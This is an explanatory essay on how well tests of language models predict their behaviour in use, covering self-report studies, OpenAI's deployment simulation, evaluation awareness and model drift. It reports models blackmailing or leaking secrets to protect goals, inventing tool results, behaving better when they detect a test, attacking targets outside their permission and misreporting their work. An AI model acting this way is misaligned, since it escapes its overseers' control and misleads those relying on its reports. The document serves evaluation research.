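Researchers who study language models have taken up psychologists' debate over the person and the situation. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a standard personality questionnaire to four models and to two frameworks for running a model as an agent. The models answered it under neutral conditions and again after the prompt placed them in one of six locations, such as a bar or a workplace, or told them they had just experienced one of six life events, such as a divorce or losing a job.

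Under neutral conditions, the scores hardly varied between trials. They changed when the model was given a context, and the size of the change depended on the program around the model. GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score, out of a maximum of 60, usually fell by about 2 points when the model ran on its own. Inside AutoGen, one of the frameworks, it fell by nearly 20 points in several contexts. So it isn't clear that "this model is conscientious" is a statement about the model.

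One weakness of the questionnaire is that the prompt told the model to take the context into account. A model told that it has just lost its job, and which then agrees that it often feels discouraged, may just be following instructions. Another weakness is that the questionnaire records how the model describes itself, without any observation of how it behaves.

A harder test uses context that should make no difference. Some psychologists have reported that people are more helpful when they can smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, although critics question the experiments. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on models by placing a short story about a pleasant picnic, an ordinary morning or a foul smell before a moral question, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run driver.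 They used 30 stories and 30 pictures.

In one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, unpleasant stories lowered the probability of choosing the right action by more than 30 percentage points on average, even where the right action was clear. Pleasant and neutral stories lowered it in that model too. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by at most a little over 10 points in any model. Much of the larger drop therefore seems to come from adding a story of any kind, and less of it from the story's mood. The largest of the four models, GPT-4.1, was mostly unaffected when it judged other people's conduct, but unpleasant stories still made it slightly less likely to choose the right action itself in the clear cases.

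Some effects of context are regular enough to predict. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) describes models choosing whether to buy a premium product. On average, they were more than twice as likely to choose it when the prompt suggested pleasure as when it suggested usefulness, and the effect had the same direction in every model. Describing the purchase as a special treat rather than a normal one raised the rate by 248 per cent, while paying with a gift card instead of a current account raised it by only 36 per cent. A forecast of whether a model buys premium products would therefore be poor unless it included conditions such as whether the purchase was described as a treat. The children at summer camp likewise looked more consistent once observers recorded what had provoked them.

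If a model has a stable tendency behind its changing answers, something inside it should correspond to that tendency. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, looked for this in one model with 8 billion parameters. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to one kind of content. One feature responded to 347 of 500 descriptions of conscientious reactions and 31 of 500 descriptions of careless reactions to the same situations. After the researchers reworded every description, the figures were 349 and 20.

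They then turned such features up or down while the model gave advice in situations they had not used in the search, and the advice shifted towards or away from the trait. Such a feature is something like the causal basis that Lewis wanted for a disposition, and it can act in many situations. But a feature that can move behaviour when turned up may not be what normally drives it. The selection was also lenient, since a feature qualified if it had the expected effect on a single trial question.

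### From preferring to doing

In all these experiments, models picked options or described themselves. A preference would be more useful for forecasting if it also predicted what a model does when nobody asks about preferences.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They fitted utilities to each model's choices among outcomes, including lives saved in various countries and political policies, and the utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. Then they had each model write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won. The model had ranked this outcome highly in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three other models judged the two pieces without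 seeing the prompts.

If preferences motivated the writer, the work for the favoured outcome should have been better. Excluding ties, the judges chose that work in 51.2 per cent of pairs, about what chance would produce. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect.

Zhou and Ackerman showed that the models could write better and that the judges could tell good work from bad. When they added a plea to try hard, the judges preferred the result in 76.8 per cent of pairs. What the sponsor would fund also affected the work in extreme cases. When it was something plainly harmful, the models' work won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work for which the prompt mentioned no sponsor. So a model can consistently choose one outcome over another and still work no harder for it. Similarly, a man may always say he would rather his money went to famine relief than to opera,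 but do his job exactly as before when his employer switches its donations from one to the other.

Other behaviour may follow preferences more closely. Zhou and Ackerman cite research by Katarina Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and some of their refusals. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict the models' choices in the final round of games, where there is nothing left to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with. How wrong they were about the partner's money or the environment depended on the game and the model.

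### Does a model know its own profile?

It would save a lot of testing if a model could report what it would do. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared such self-reports with other ways of predicting a model's behaviour. Their nine tests measured behaviours such as lying under pressure, misusing tools, and breaking company policy while working as an airline's booking agent. They tested nine models and ran three of the most advanced both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which gave twelve entries.

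Each test covers a range of conditions. In one, the model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, and the user then insists that another answer is right. The conditions are school and university subjects, and the test measures how often the model gives up its correct answer in each subject. Blandfort and Pawar obtained a prediction for every subject and correlated the predictions with the measured rates. The correlation shows whether a method can predict how one model's behaviour varies across conditions, a pattern the camp researchers called an if-then profile, but not whether the predicted rates are too high or too low overall.

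The table gives the average correlation for the main methods across the nine tests.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's description of what it would do | 0.04 |
| The model's actual behaviour in newly written, similar scenarios | 0.14 |
| The model's description of what AI agents in general would do | 0.16 |
| The model's prediction for itself, after seeing the test questions | 0.24 |
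| Its prediction for AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions for themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The 0.24 is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because in the controls a model did about as well when the researchers asked it about AI agents in general, and other models' answers about *themselves* predicted its behaviour better than its own answers did. A model's answers also correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a fair theory of how AI assistants behave but little special knowledge of themselves.

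Asking a model about itself added a bias. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models estimated their own rates to be 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's.

Noise in the measured rates would keep even a perfect predictor's correlation below 1. The researchers estimated this *ceiling* for every model and test, and dropped the cases that were too noisy to use. Self-prediction with the questions in view typically reached 27 per cent of the ceiling, and the average of other models reached 69 per cent.

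The other reason is that there may be nothing individual to know. If every model finds law harder than geography, a model's profile is mostly everybody's profile. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the individual share as

```
1 − (r / c)²
```

where *r* is the correlation with other models' average behaviour and *c* is the ceiling. With an *r* of 0.6 and a *c* of 0.8, the share would be about 44 per cent. In practice it ran from about 4 per cent on general knowledge to about 97 per cent on the airline's policy. Self-description did badly even on the tests where models differed most.

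The correlation of 0.14 bears most directly on whether behaviour predicts behaviour. To get it, the researchers had another model write new scenarios from a description of each condition, then measured how the model under test behaved in them. Showing the scenario writer the real test questions did not help, as the correlation was 0.11. An agent's own behaviour in similar situations was therefore a much worse guide than other agents' behaviour in the same situation. Two scenarios that match the same description may differ in the features that affect the model's behaviour. With people, too, a stranger's behaviour in a predicament can tell us more about how a friend would act in it than the friend's behaviour in one that only sounds similar.

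The results varied widely around these averages, though. Other models' behaviour predicted general knowledge at 0.83 and the airline test at −0.09, although the airline figure is uncertain because that test had only seven conditions. On a test in which agents could resort to blackmail or leaking secrets to protect their goals, new scenarios were better predictors than other models, at 0.56 against 0.30. Other models can help only if somebody has already measured them in the conditions of interest, so they are no use for predicting behaviour in a situation that nobody has been able to stage.

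The study was also limited because some of the most advanced models never misbehaved in certain tests, which left no profile to predict for them there. The results don't show whether these models would behave as well elsewhere or had recognised that they were being tested.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models became better at narrow self-predictions like those they had practised, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training.

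### When self-reports do predict

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, 2026) found conditions in which models' statements about themselves were more useful for predicting their behaviour. Earlier studies had mostly used broad personality questionnaires, which predict single acts poorly in people too. Kocielnik and colleagues also used questions based on Ajzen's theory of how intentions lead to action. These questions ask about one specific behaviour, such as how carefully the model intends to turn over cards in a particular game.

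They ran 11 models under dozens of slightly different settings and checked whether, for example, a model acted more cautiously under the settings where it had stated a more cautious intention. In some runs the questions and the task were in the same conversation, and in others the task came in a new conversation with no record of the model's answers. The last column shows how well a model's behaviour in one kind of run matched its behaviour in the other.

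| Task | Statement and behaviour, same conversation | Statement and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one kind of run and in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Giving in to others' opinions | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risky card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Scores on the broad questionnaire predicted almost nothing, even within one conversation.

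In the second row, models said much the same about giving in whether or not the task followed, but their behaviour depended on whether the statement was still in their context. Asking the question had influenced the behaviour it was supposed to predict. A tester who asks a model what it will do and then tests it in the same conversation could wrongly conclude that its statements are a good guide to what it does in other conversations.

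The link between what models said about themselves and what they did held up better for honesty about confidence, where most of it survived the change of conversation. For implicit bias, the link was extremely stable but reversed. Under the settings where a model stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes, it tended to show more of them. A forecaster who knows about a reliable reversal can still use it to predict behaviour. But pooled over the tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a clear positive link in separate conversations. Giving a model a character to play made its statements about itself more consistent but did not make its behaviour match them.

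These results are compatible with the 0.04 because the studies asked different questions. Kocielnik and colleagues asked whether small changes in what a model says accompany small changes in what it does on a single task, while Blandfort and Pawar asked whether a model can tell which of many situations will bring out a behaviour. Similarly, a person might know that she is more determined to exercise this week than last without knowing whether she is more likely to skip the gym after a bad day or a good one.

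### Which tendencies survive?

Coarse claims about a model's preferences hold best across contexts. If a model ranks preventing a catastrophe above receiving money in the context of a news article, it will very probably do the same in a school essay, because the two outcomes are so far apart in its ranking that a shift of a few places would not reverse them. Comparisons between models also have some support. If one model is bolder than another in investment decisions, it is reasonable to guess that it is also bolder in medical ones, though Grok 4 shows that this guess can be badly wrong. Neither kind of claim gives the probability of a particular act.

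Claims that name what triggers a behaviour can also hold across contexts, as with the models that bought premium products as a treat. But many of these claims describe AI assistants in general. If a model abandons correct answers more often in some subjects than in others, competing models probably show much of the same pattern.

A model's exact trade-offs and personality scores on one task should not be assumed to hold on others. It also should not be assumed that what a model picks predicts how hard it works, or that what it says about itself predicts what it does, until someone has tested that particular link.

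A claim about a model's behaviour that mentions no context is usually still based on one, most often a bare question with nothing else in the prompt. Testing a few other tasks may not reveal that the claim fails elsewhere. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered bare questions, it ranked preventing a single human death above preventing AI self-modification, whichever of seven world regions the person came from. It did the same when writing news articles and Reddit posts, so an auditor who tested only these three contexts would have found no exceptions. When writing school essays, it reversed this order for six of the seven regions.

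## Do tests of an AI system predict its behaviour in use?

An AI company can test a new model on any prompts it chooses, but after release other people choose the prompts. They also use the model through a finished product, with instructions and tools that the testers may not have had. The company therefore has to use the model's behaviour in tests to predict its behaviour under different conditions.

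Suppose testers send a model 1,000 requests for help with fraud, and it helps with 20. They have learnt something of this form:

```
If it gets prompts like these, in a set-up like this one,
        the model helps with fraud about 2 per cent of the time.
```

The company wants to know what the model does if it gets users' prompts in the actual product. The 2 per cent figure applies there only if the test prompts are representative, the surroundings match in every way that matters, and the model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test.

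Test prompts are rarely representative of ordinary use, because harmful replies are rare and testers look for them where they are most likely. In this invented example, one conversation in 1,000 contains a trick prompt.

| | Fails on trick prompts | Fails on ordinary prompts | Failures per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 0.01% | 30 |
| New model | 10% | 0.03% | 40 |

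A company that tested only trick prompts would conclude that the new model fails half as often as the old one, although it fails a third more often in use.

Surroundings matter most for agents. Testers may give an agent a fake database that always answers at once, while the real one is sometimes slow or out of date. A model could also behave differently when it recognises a test, like Nora, who was frank except when she noticed that somebody was testing her.

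### Replaying old conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that reduces all three problems. They work at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, so they could use records of what people had actually typed. Their method, *deployment simulation*, has five steps:

1. **Sample.** They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and remove the rest.
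2. **Regenerate.** The new model writes the next reply.
3. **Audit.** An automated system searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. **Forecast.** They fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. **Check.** If OpenAI releases the model, they apply the same procedure to real conversations with it and compare the two rates.

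Suppose a man asks the old model about a rash, reads its answer, and then asks whether he should see a doctor. The new model receives this conversation and answers the last question. The situation and the history are the same, except that the old model wrote the earlier answer. The simulation also stops after one reply, so it can't show how people would adapt to the new model. In early trials, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

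Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. They came from four successive models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, in the versions that reason before answering. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Some were forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a search. Another OpenAI model graded the replies.

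The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and people who hadn't agreed to let OpenAI use their data. The rates therefore describe a large part of ChatGPT's use, but not all of it.

### How good were the forecasts?

The researchers compared their forecasts with two simpler ones. The first came from OpenAI's usual difficult prompts, which are real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. These prompts covered nine categories of forbidden content. The second forecast was that each misbehaviour would be exactly as common with the new model as with the old one.

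The simulation usually predicted correctly whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. In the nine categories that also had difficult prompts, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 (92 per cent), and the difficult prompts did so for seven (54 per cent). When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, for example, the rate of unsafe replies about violent crime rose from 1.8 to 4.1 per cent on the difficult prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies in use.

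Thirteen cases from three releases is a small sample, though, and three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model had given an unsafe reply to the extremism prompts, so they couldn't indicate a direction of change. Without these three cases, the simulation got nine out of ten right and the difficult prompts seven. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation got eight right and the difficult prompts nine.

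Williams and colleagues also compared the forecast rates with the realised ones for three releases. Across 60 pairs, the two correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 10 counts the same as a rise from 10 to 100. This correlation makes the forecasts look better than they are, because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation with the realised rates of about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

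The naive forecast was therefore hard to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than the naive forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. If the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well about two times in three. The table gives some of the simulation's best and worst forecasts, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
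|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, the simulation correctly predicted that one kind of lie would become three times as common, which nobody could have predicted from the old rate. In the last row, its estimate was too low by a factor of 21. Calculator hacking is when the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something.

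The simulation beat the naive forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine whose rates changed less. Nobody knows before release which categories will change, so forecasters can't simply use the simulation for those and the old rate for the rest.

The simulation predicted directions better than rates, likely in part because the researchers predicted a direction by comparing simulated rates for the old and new models. If the simulation makes hateful replies look too rare for both models, the comparison can still be right.

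The developer studied its own models with its own graders and mostly private data, so outsiders can't repeat the main analysis. The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before the release, then improved the procedure and revised the forecasts after the release but before looking at the results. They reported several unfavourable findings, including that the original forecasts had not beaten the naive one either. They also corrected a copying error in GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which had made their method look better than it was.

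Outsiders can try a weaker version with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues' forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 64 per cent of the time. Real conversations, even old ones, may still be a better basis for forecasts than invented ones. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, scenarios that another model wrote to resemble a test were a poor guide.

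The audit in step 3 has had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found it when they ran the audit on simulated conversations with that model. If OpenAI had run the same audit before releasing the model, it would have known about this behaviour. But finding one common misbehaviour in retrospect can't show how well the audit would find others, and very rare failures are likely to be missing from any sample of this size.

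### Changed prompts or an imperfect copy?

A forecast can miss because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulation isn't a faithful copy of the product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running one more simulation, after the release, in which GPT-5.4 continued conversations that people had had with GPT-5.4 itself. That gave them three rates for each misbehaviour:

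```
A = GPT-5.4 simulated on GPT-5.2's conversations (the forecast)
B = GPT-5.4 simulated on its own conversations
C = GPT-5.4 in actual use

C/A  =  (B/A)  ×  (C/B)
```

Only the conversations differ between A and B, and only the surroundings differ between B and C. If the new conversations double a rate and the real surroundings halve it, the two effects cancel and the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

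The largest errors came mainly from differences in the surroundings. With a perfect copy of the product, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the surroundings must account for a factor of at least 21/2.5, or about 8. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that produced the simulated replies and the software that serves users. OpenAI has since fixed that difference, so later forecasts should show whether they are right.

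This is fairly encouraging, since engineers can improve a copy of a product but can't decide what people will ask. Agentic use is harder to copy, because a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls on one task, and each can depend on files that earlier calls changed. Developers also can't just run an unreleased agent on the real files, because it might do the damage they are trying to forecast.

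Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of real responses and read-only access to some services. A judge, also a language model, then saw a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. Without this help for the simulator, the judge picked the simulated run 11.6 per cent of the time. With it, the judge did so 49.5 per cent of the time, about as often as if it were guessing. The researchers had used the same judge to refine the simulator, so another judge might tell the two apart more easily.

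Companies that build on other firms' models face the same difficulty. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, tests changes to its customer-service agents on simulated conversations. A batch of 100 takes less than ten minutes, and the tests have caught failed tool calls before they reached customers. But in these simulations, any tool that could change a record returns a made-up response. Nubank therefore can't learn from them how its own systems would react, how long they would take or what lasting effects the agent would have, and it still relies on live trials to decide what to release.

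### Detecting a test, saying so and acting on it

Researchers have used the term *evaluation awareness* for several different things: a model's ability to detect a test when asked to, its saying in its reasoning that it is being tested, and its acting differently because of the test. Evidence of one is not evidence of the others.

Models are very good at detecting traditional tests. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of transcripts as tests in every group of traditional tests, but only 5.38 per cent in real conversations. They mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. In most of the real conversations they mislabelled, people were trying out the model for fun or asking for help with schoolwork.

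In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues found that the most advanced models could tell test transcripts from real ones much better than chance, as *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), other researchers found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 could often work out exactly what a test of its conduct was for.

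But these models were given a whole transcript and asked a direct question about it. A model may be able to recognise a test when asked, yet not consider during a task whether it is being tested.

Researchers read the reasoning that models write before they answer, to see what the models say without being asked. In tests of its conduct, GPT-5.2 stated that it was in a test in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of runs, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. It reasoned about how its work was being overseen or scored, which Williams and colleagues call *metagaming*, in 62 to 76 per cent of those test runs and 0.12 per cent of real conversations. On all these measures, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones, which supports the idea that replayed conversations mostly don't look like tests.

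What a model writes may still be a poor guide to what it has detected. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six models that anyone can download and found in each a pattern of internal activity that distinguished test questions from ordinary conversations. Given one of each, they could use the pattern to identify the test question more than 70 per cent of the time when they measured it at the best place in the model. Yet between 93.9 and 99.8 per cent of the models' replies to test questions showed no sign that the model had noticed a test. The strength of the pattern was also only weakly correlated with whether a reply showed such a sign, with correlations below 0.19 for every model.

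This link is weak partly because so few replies show any sign of awareness. Even in the model that showed it most, only 6 per cent did, and at that rate a perfect match with the pattern could not produce a correlation much above 0.4. But in four of the six models the pattern did no better than patterns chosen at random, so rarity isn't the whole explanation. When Heidari and colleagues artificially strengthened the pattern in four of the models, those models did mention tests more often.

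Whether models *act* differently matters most to a forecaster. Suppose a model breaks a rule 5 per cent of the time when it suspects nothing and 1 per cent of the time when it thinks it is in a test. If it recognises 99 per cent of tests, and mistakes 5 per cent of real conversations for tests, the two rates are

```
in tests:   0.99 × 1%  +  0.01 × 5%  ≈  1.0%
in use:     0.05 × 1%  +  0.95 × 5%  =  4.8%
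```

If the model broke the rule equally often either way, its ability to recognise tests would do no harm to the forecast.

Anthropic has some experimental evidence that recognising a test affects how a model behaves. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests less and misbehaved more when the company weakened the model's internal features that respond to fake or suspicious content. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that newer open models mention tests more often and that this makes the models look safer than they are, according to Bharadwaj's summary on the Alignment Forum.

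The effect is sometimes small, and its direction can vary. When researchers added such statements to the reasoning of eight open models, or removed them, the answers changed only slightly. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that the effect depends on the test's supposed purpose. One model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that the user was testing its limits. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also concludes that detection and behaviour are only weakly linked in open models, though it studied the effect on behaviour in depth in only one model.

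After discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test, testers can trust the rest only if models say what they have noticed. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* warns that this kind of monitoring will miss a model that adjusts its behaviour without saying why.

### Two tests of the same model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and could go beyond the target it has permission to work on. Without the safeguards of the finished product, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond that target 48 per cent of the time, while Astra never did.

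AISI also tested whether the two models would stay within bounds on simulated computer networks, with OpenAI's standard safeguards off. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside its permitted targets in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol. In some runs, Astra carried on after being told explicitly that anything not on the list of permitted targets was out of bounds.

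So Astra ranks as the safer model on the first test and the more dangerous one on the second. Both rankings can be right, because the tests measure responses to different triggers. But neither supports the claim that Astra in general stays, or doesn't stay, within its authority. Anyone predicting its conduct in a third setting needs to know which test that setting resembles.

Evaluation awareness makes the comparison harder to interpret. The newsletter Transformer notes that Astra often considered that AISI's network might be a simulation, so it might have behaved better on a real one. AISI also pointed out that other companies' models had wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated before doing things they weren't allowed to do in it. A model that misbehaves only when it thinks it is in a simulation could therefore still misbehave in real use, if it fails to recognise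 that its environment is real.

In a third test, a deployment simulation, OpenAI had Astra redo more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Of the three results, this is the best guide to behaviour in everyday coding at OpenAI, but it doesn't show that Astra would also behave better than Sol as a security tester with an impossible task.

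### One name, several models

Even an accurate test describes a model only as it was when it was tested. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that the companies that host models can change the model, its safety rules or the servers without changing the address to which a customer's software sends requests. Some changes are public, as when OpenAI updated two models in October 2026, keeping their names but publishing new safety results (*GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, 2026). Customers may discover other changes only when something stops working.

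To detect a change in a model, a tester needs to know how much its answers vary when the model stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When they repeated questions to the same version, 2.8 per cent of answers changed for one model and 7.0 per cent for the other. The differences between the March and June versions were much larger on several tasks. More recently, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

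A model's tendencies do not all change together, so how long a test result stays accurate depends on which tendency was tested. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to moral questions in June and August, using the same settings. The effect of option order had roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091, while the effect of changing the verb was −0.273 both times. The model had also begun refusing to answer two questions about vets.

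*Test Before You Deploy* recommends that customers write down what their software needs from a model and rerun automatic checks before accepting an update. This is sensible, but customers who don't know about an update can't test it first, so the best they can do is repeat the checks regularly.

A model's behaviour in use can also change even if the model stays the same. Students ask different things in exam season than in August, and a news event can prompt many questions that hardly anyone asked the week before. The company may also rewrite the *system prompt*, the instructions it puts before every conversation.

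Williams and colleagues tracked weekly misbehaviour rates for the first three models. For the typical category, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, but the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI changed the system prompt and made other adjustments during these periods, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the weekly variation was due to users.

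Chance must explain some of it too. The GPT-5.1 sample contained about 50,000 conversations a week, and unsafe replies about self-harm occurred at a rate of 5.5 per 100,000, so an average week would have contained about three. The count could double from two one week to four the next by chance alone.

If the weekly variation is mostly real, a company should base its forecasts on its most recent conversations, as Williams and colleagues suggest. It should also date any rate it publishes, because a claim such as "this model invents search results twice in 1,000 replies" is about the particular few weeks of use in which the rate was measured.

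### When nobody can check the forecast

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model had sometimes gone beyond its permissions and hadn't always accurately disclosed what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had improved in other ways, such as giving up less easily when a task became difficult, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. This persistence may be related to the model exceeding its permissions, since an agent that keeps trying has more chances to do so.

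Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report didn't name the evaluations.

OpenAI in effect acted on a conditional prediction that, if released, GPT-6.1 Astra would overstep its authority and misreport its work too often. The company held the model back, so the condition was never met. The fifth step of deployment simulation, in which researchers compare the forecast with real use, applies only to models that reach users.

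The decision may still have been right, just as it's right to close a bridge you expect to collapse without waiting for it to fall. But holding a model back limits what a company can learn from its own record. If a forecast is too optimistic, the company releases the model and finds out, but if it's too gloomy, the company may hold back a model that would have behaved well and never discover the mistake. A bank has the same problem with loans, since it sees which borrowers default but never learns how many of the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

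A company could partly check a forecast of bad behaviour by letting its own staff or a few closely supervised customers use the model. But these users would know the system is experimental, and they would be monitored more than usual, so this would be another test under conditions that differ from ordinary use.

The next release can't settle the matter either. In November, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI was releasing GPT-6.2 Astra instead. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's assessment that this model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of its conduct, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and showed more signs of evaluation awareness. OpenAI can now compare those results with how GPT-6.2 Astra behaves in use, but it can't make the same comparison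 for GPT-6.1.

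## Which limits on prediction remain however much is observed?

OpenAI can't check its forecast for GPT-6.1 Astra because it never released the model. But two limits remain however long a forecaster watches an agent. Any finite record of behaviour fits more than one rule for what the agent will do next, and hearing the forecast may change what the agent does.

### A box with two switches

The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby built an aluminium box with two switches and two lights. The puzzle was to work out what was inside by pressing the switches and watching the lights. Stuart Umpleby recalls in *Anecdotes* (2013) that pressing one of the switches changed the configuration inside the box, and that Ashby spent many hours at his kitchen table trying to understand it.

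Even a very simple box can be misleading. Suppose one has two internal states, A and B, and starts in A.

| State | Left switch | Right switch |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red light, stays in A | Green light, goes to B |
| B | Green light, stays in B | Red light, goes to A |

Someone who presses the left switch ten times sees ten red lights and may conclude that this switch always turns on the red light. If she then presses the right switch once and the left switch again, the light is green. The box is deterministic, and anyone with the table could predict every light by counting presses of the right switch, since an even number leaves the box in state A.

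The scientist Heinz von Foerster called a machine *trivial* if the same input always produces the same output. In a *non-trivial* machine, the output also depends on an internal state that earlier inputs can change. Salt in fresh water behaves much like a trivial machine, but the liar does not, because he remembers his sister's last question. *Mind and Machine* points out that engineers can build non-trivial machines by connecting trivial ones. An agent may therefore be hard to predict even if each of its parts is simple.

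The number of possible machines grows very quickly with the number of internal states. There are only four trivial machines with two switches and two lights. With two internal states, each of the four cells in the table can contain either light and either next state, which gives 4⁴ = 256 tables. With ten states there are 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, although many of those tables describe machines that behave alike.

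### Moore's theorem

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify a completely unknown machine of this kind, because there is always a different machine that would have given the same results.

Suppose a tester presses a box's switches 20 times and records the lights. We can use a counter to build a second box that copies the first for 20 presses and shows the opposite light on the twenty-first. If the tester presses 21 times, we can build a box that waits until the twenty-second. Testing several identical copies doesn't help, because the counter only has to count past the number of presses in the longest test.

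Fields (2012), in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, puts the result in terms of how many states a system has. Observations can show that it has at least a certain number of states, but never that it has no others. Fields adds that scientists can still build and test models, but can't prove from observations that a model is complete.

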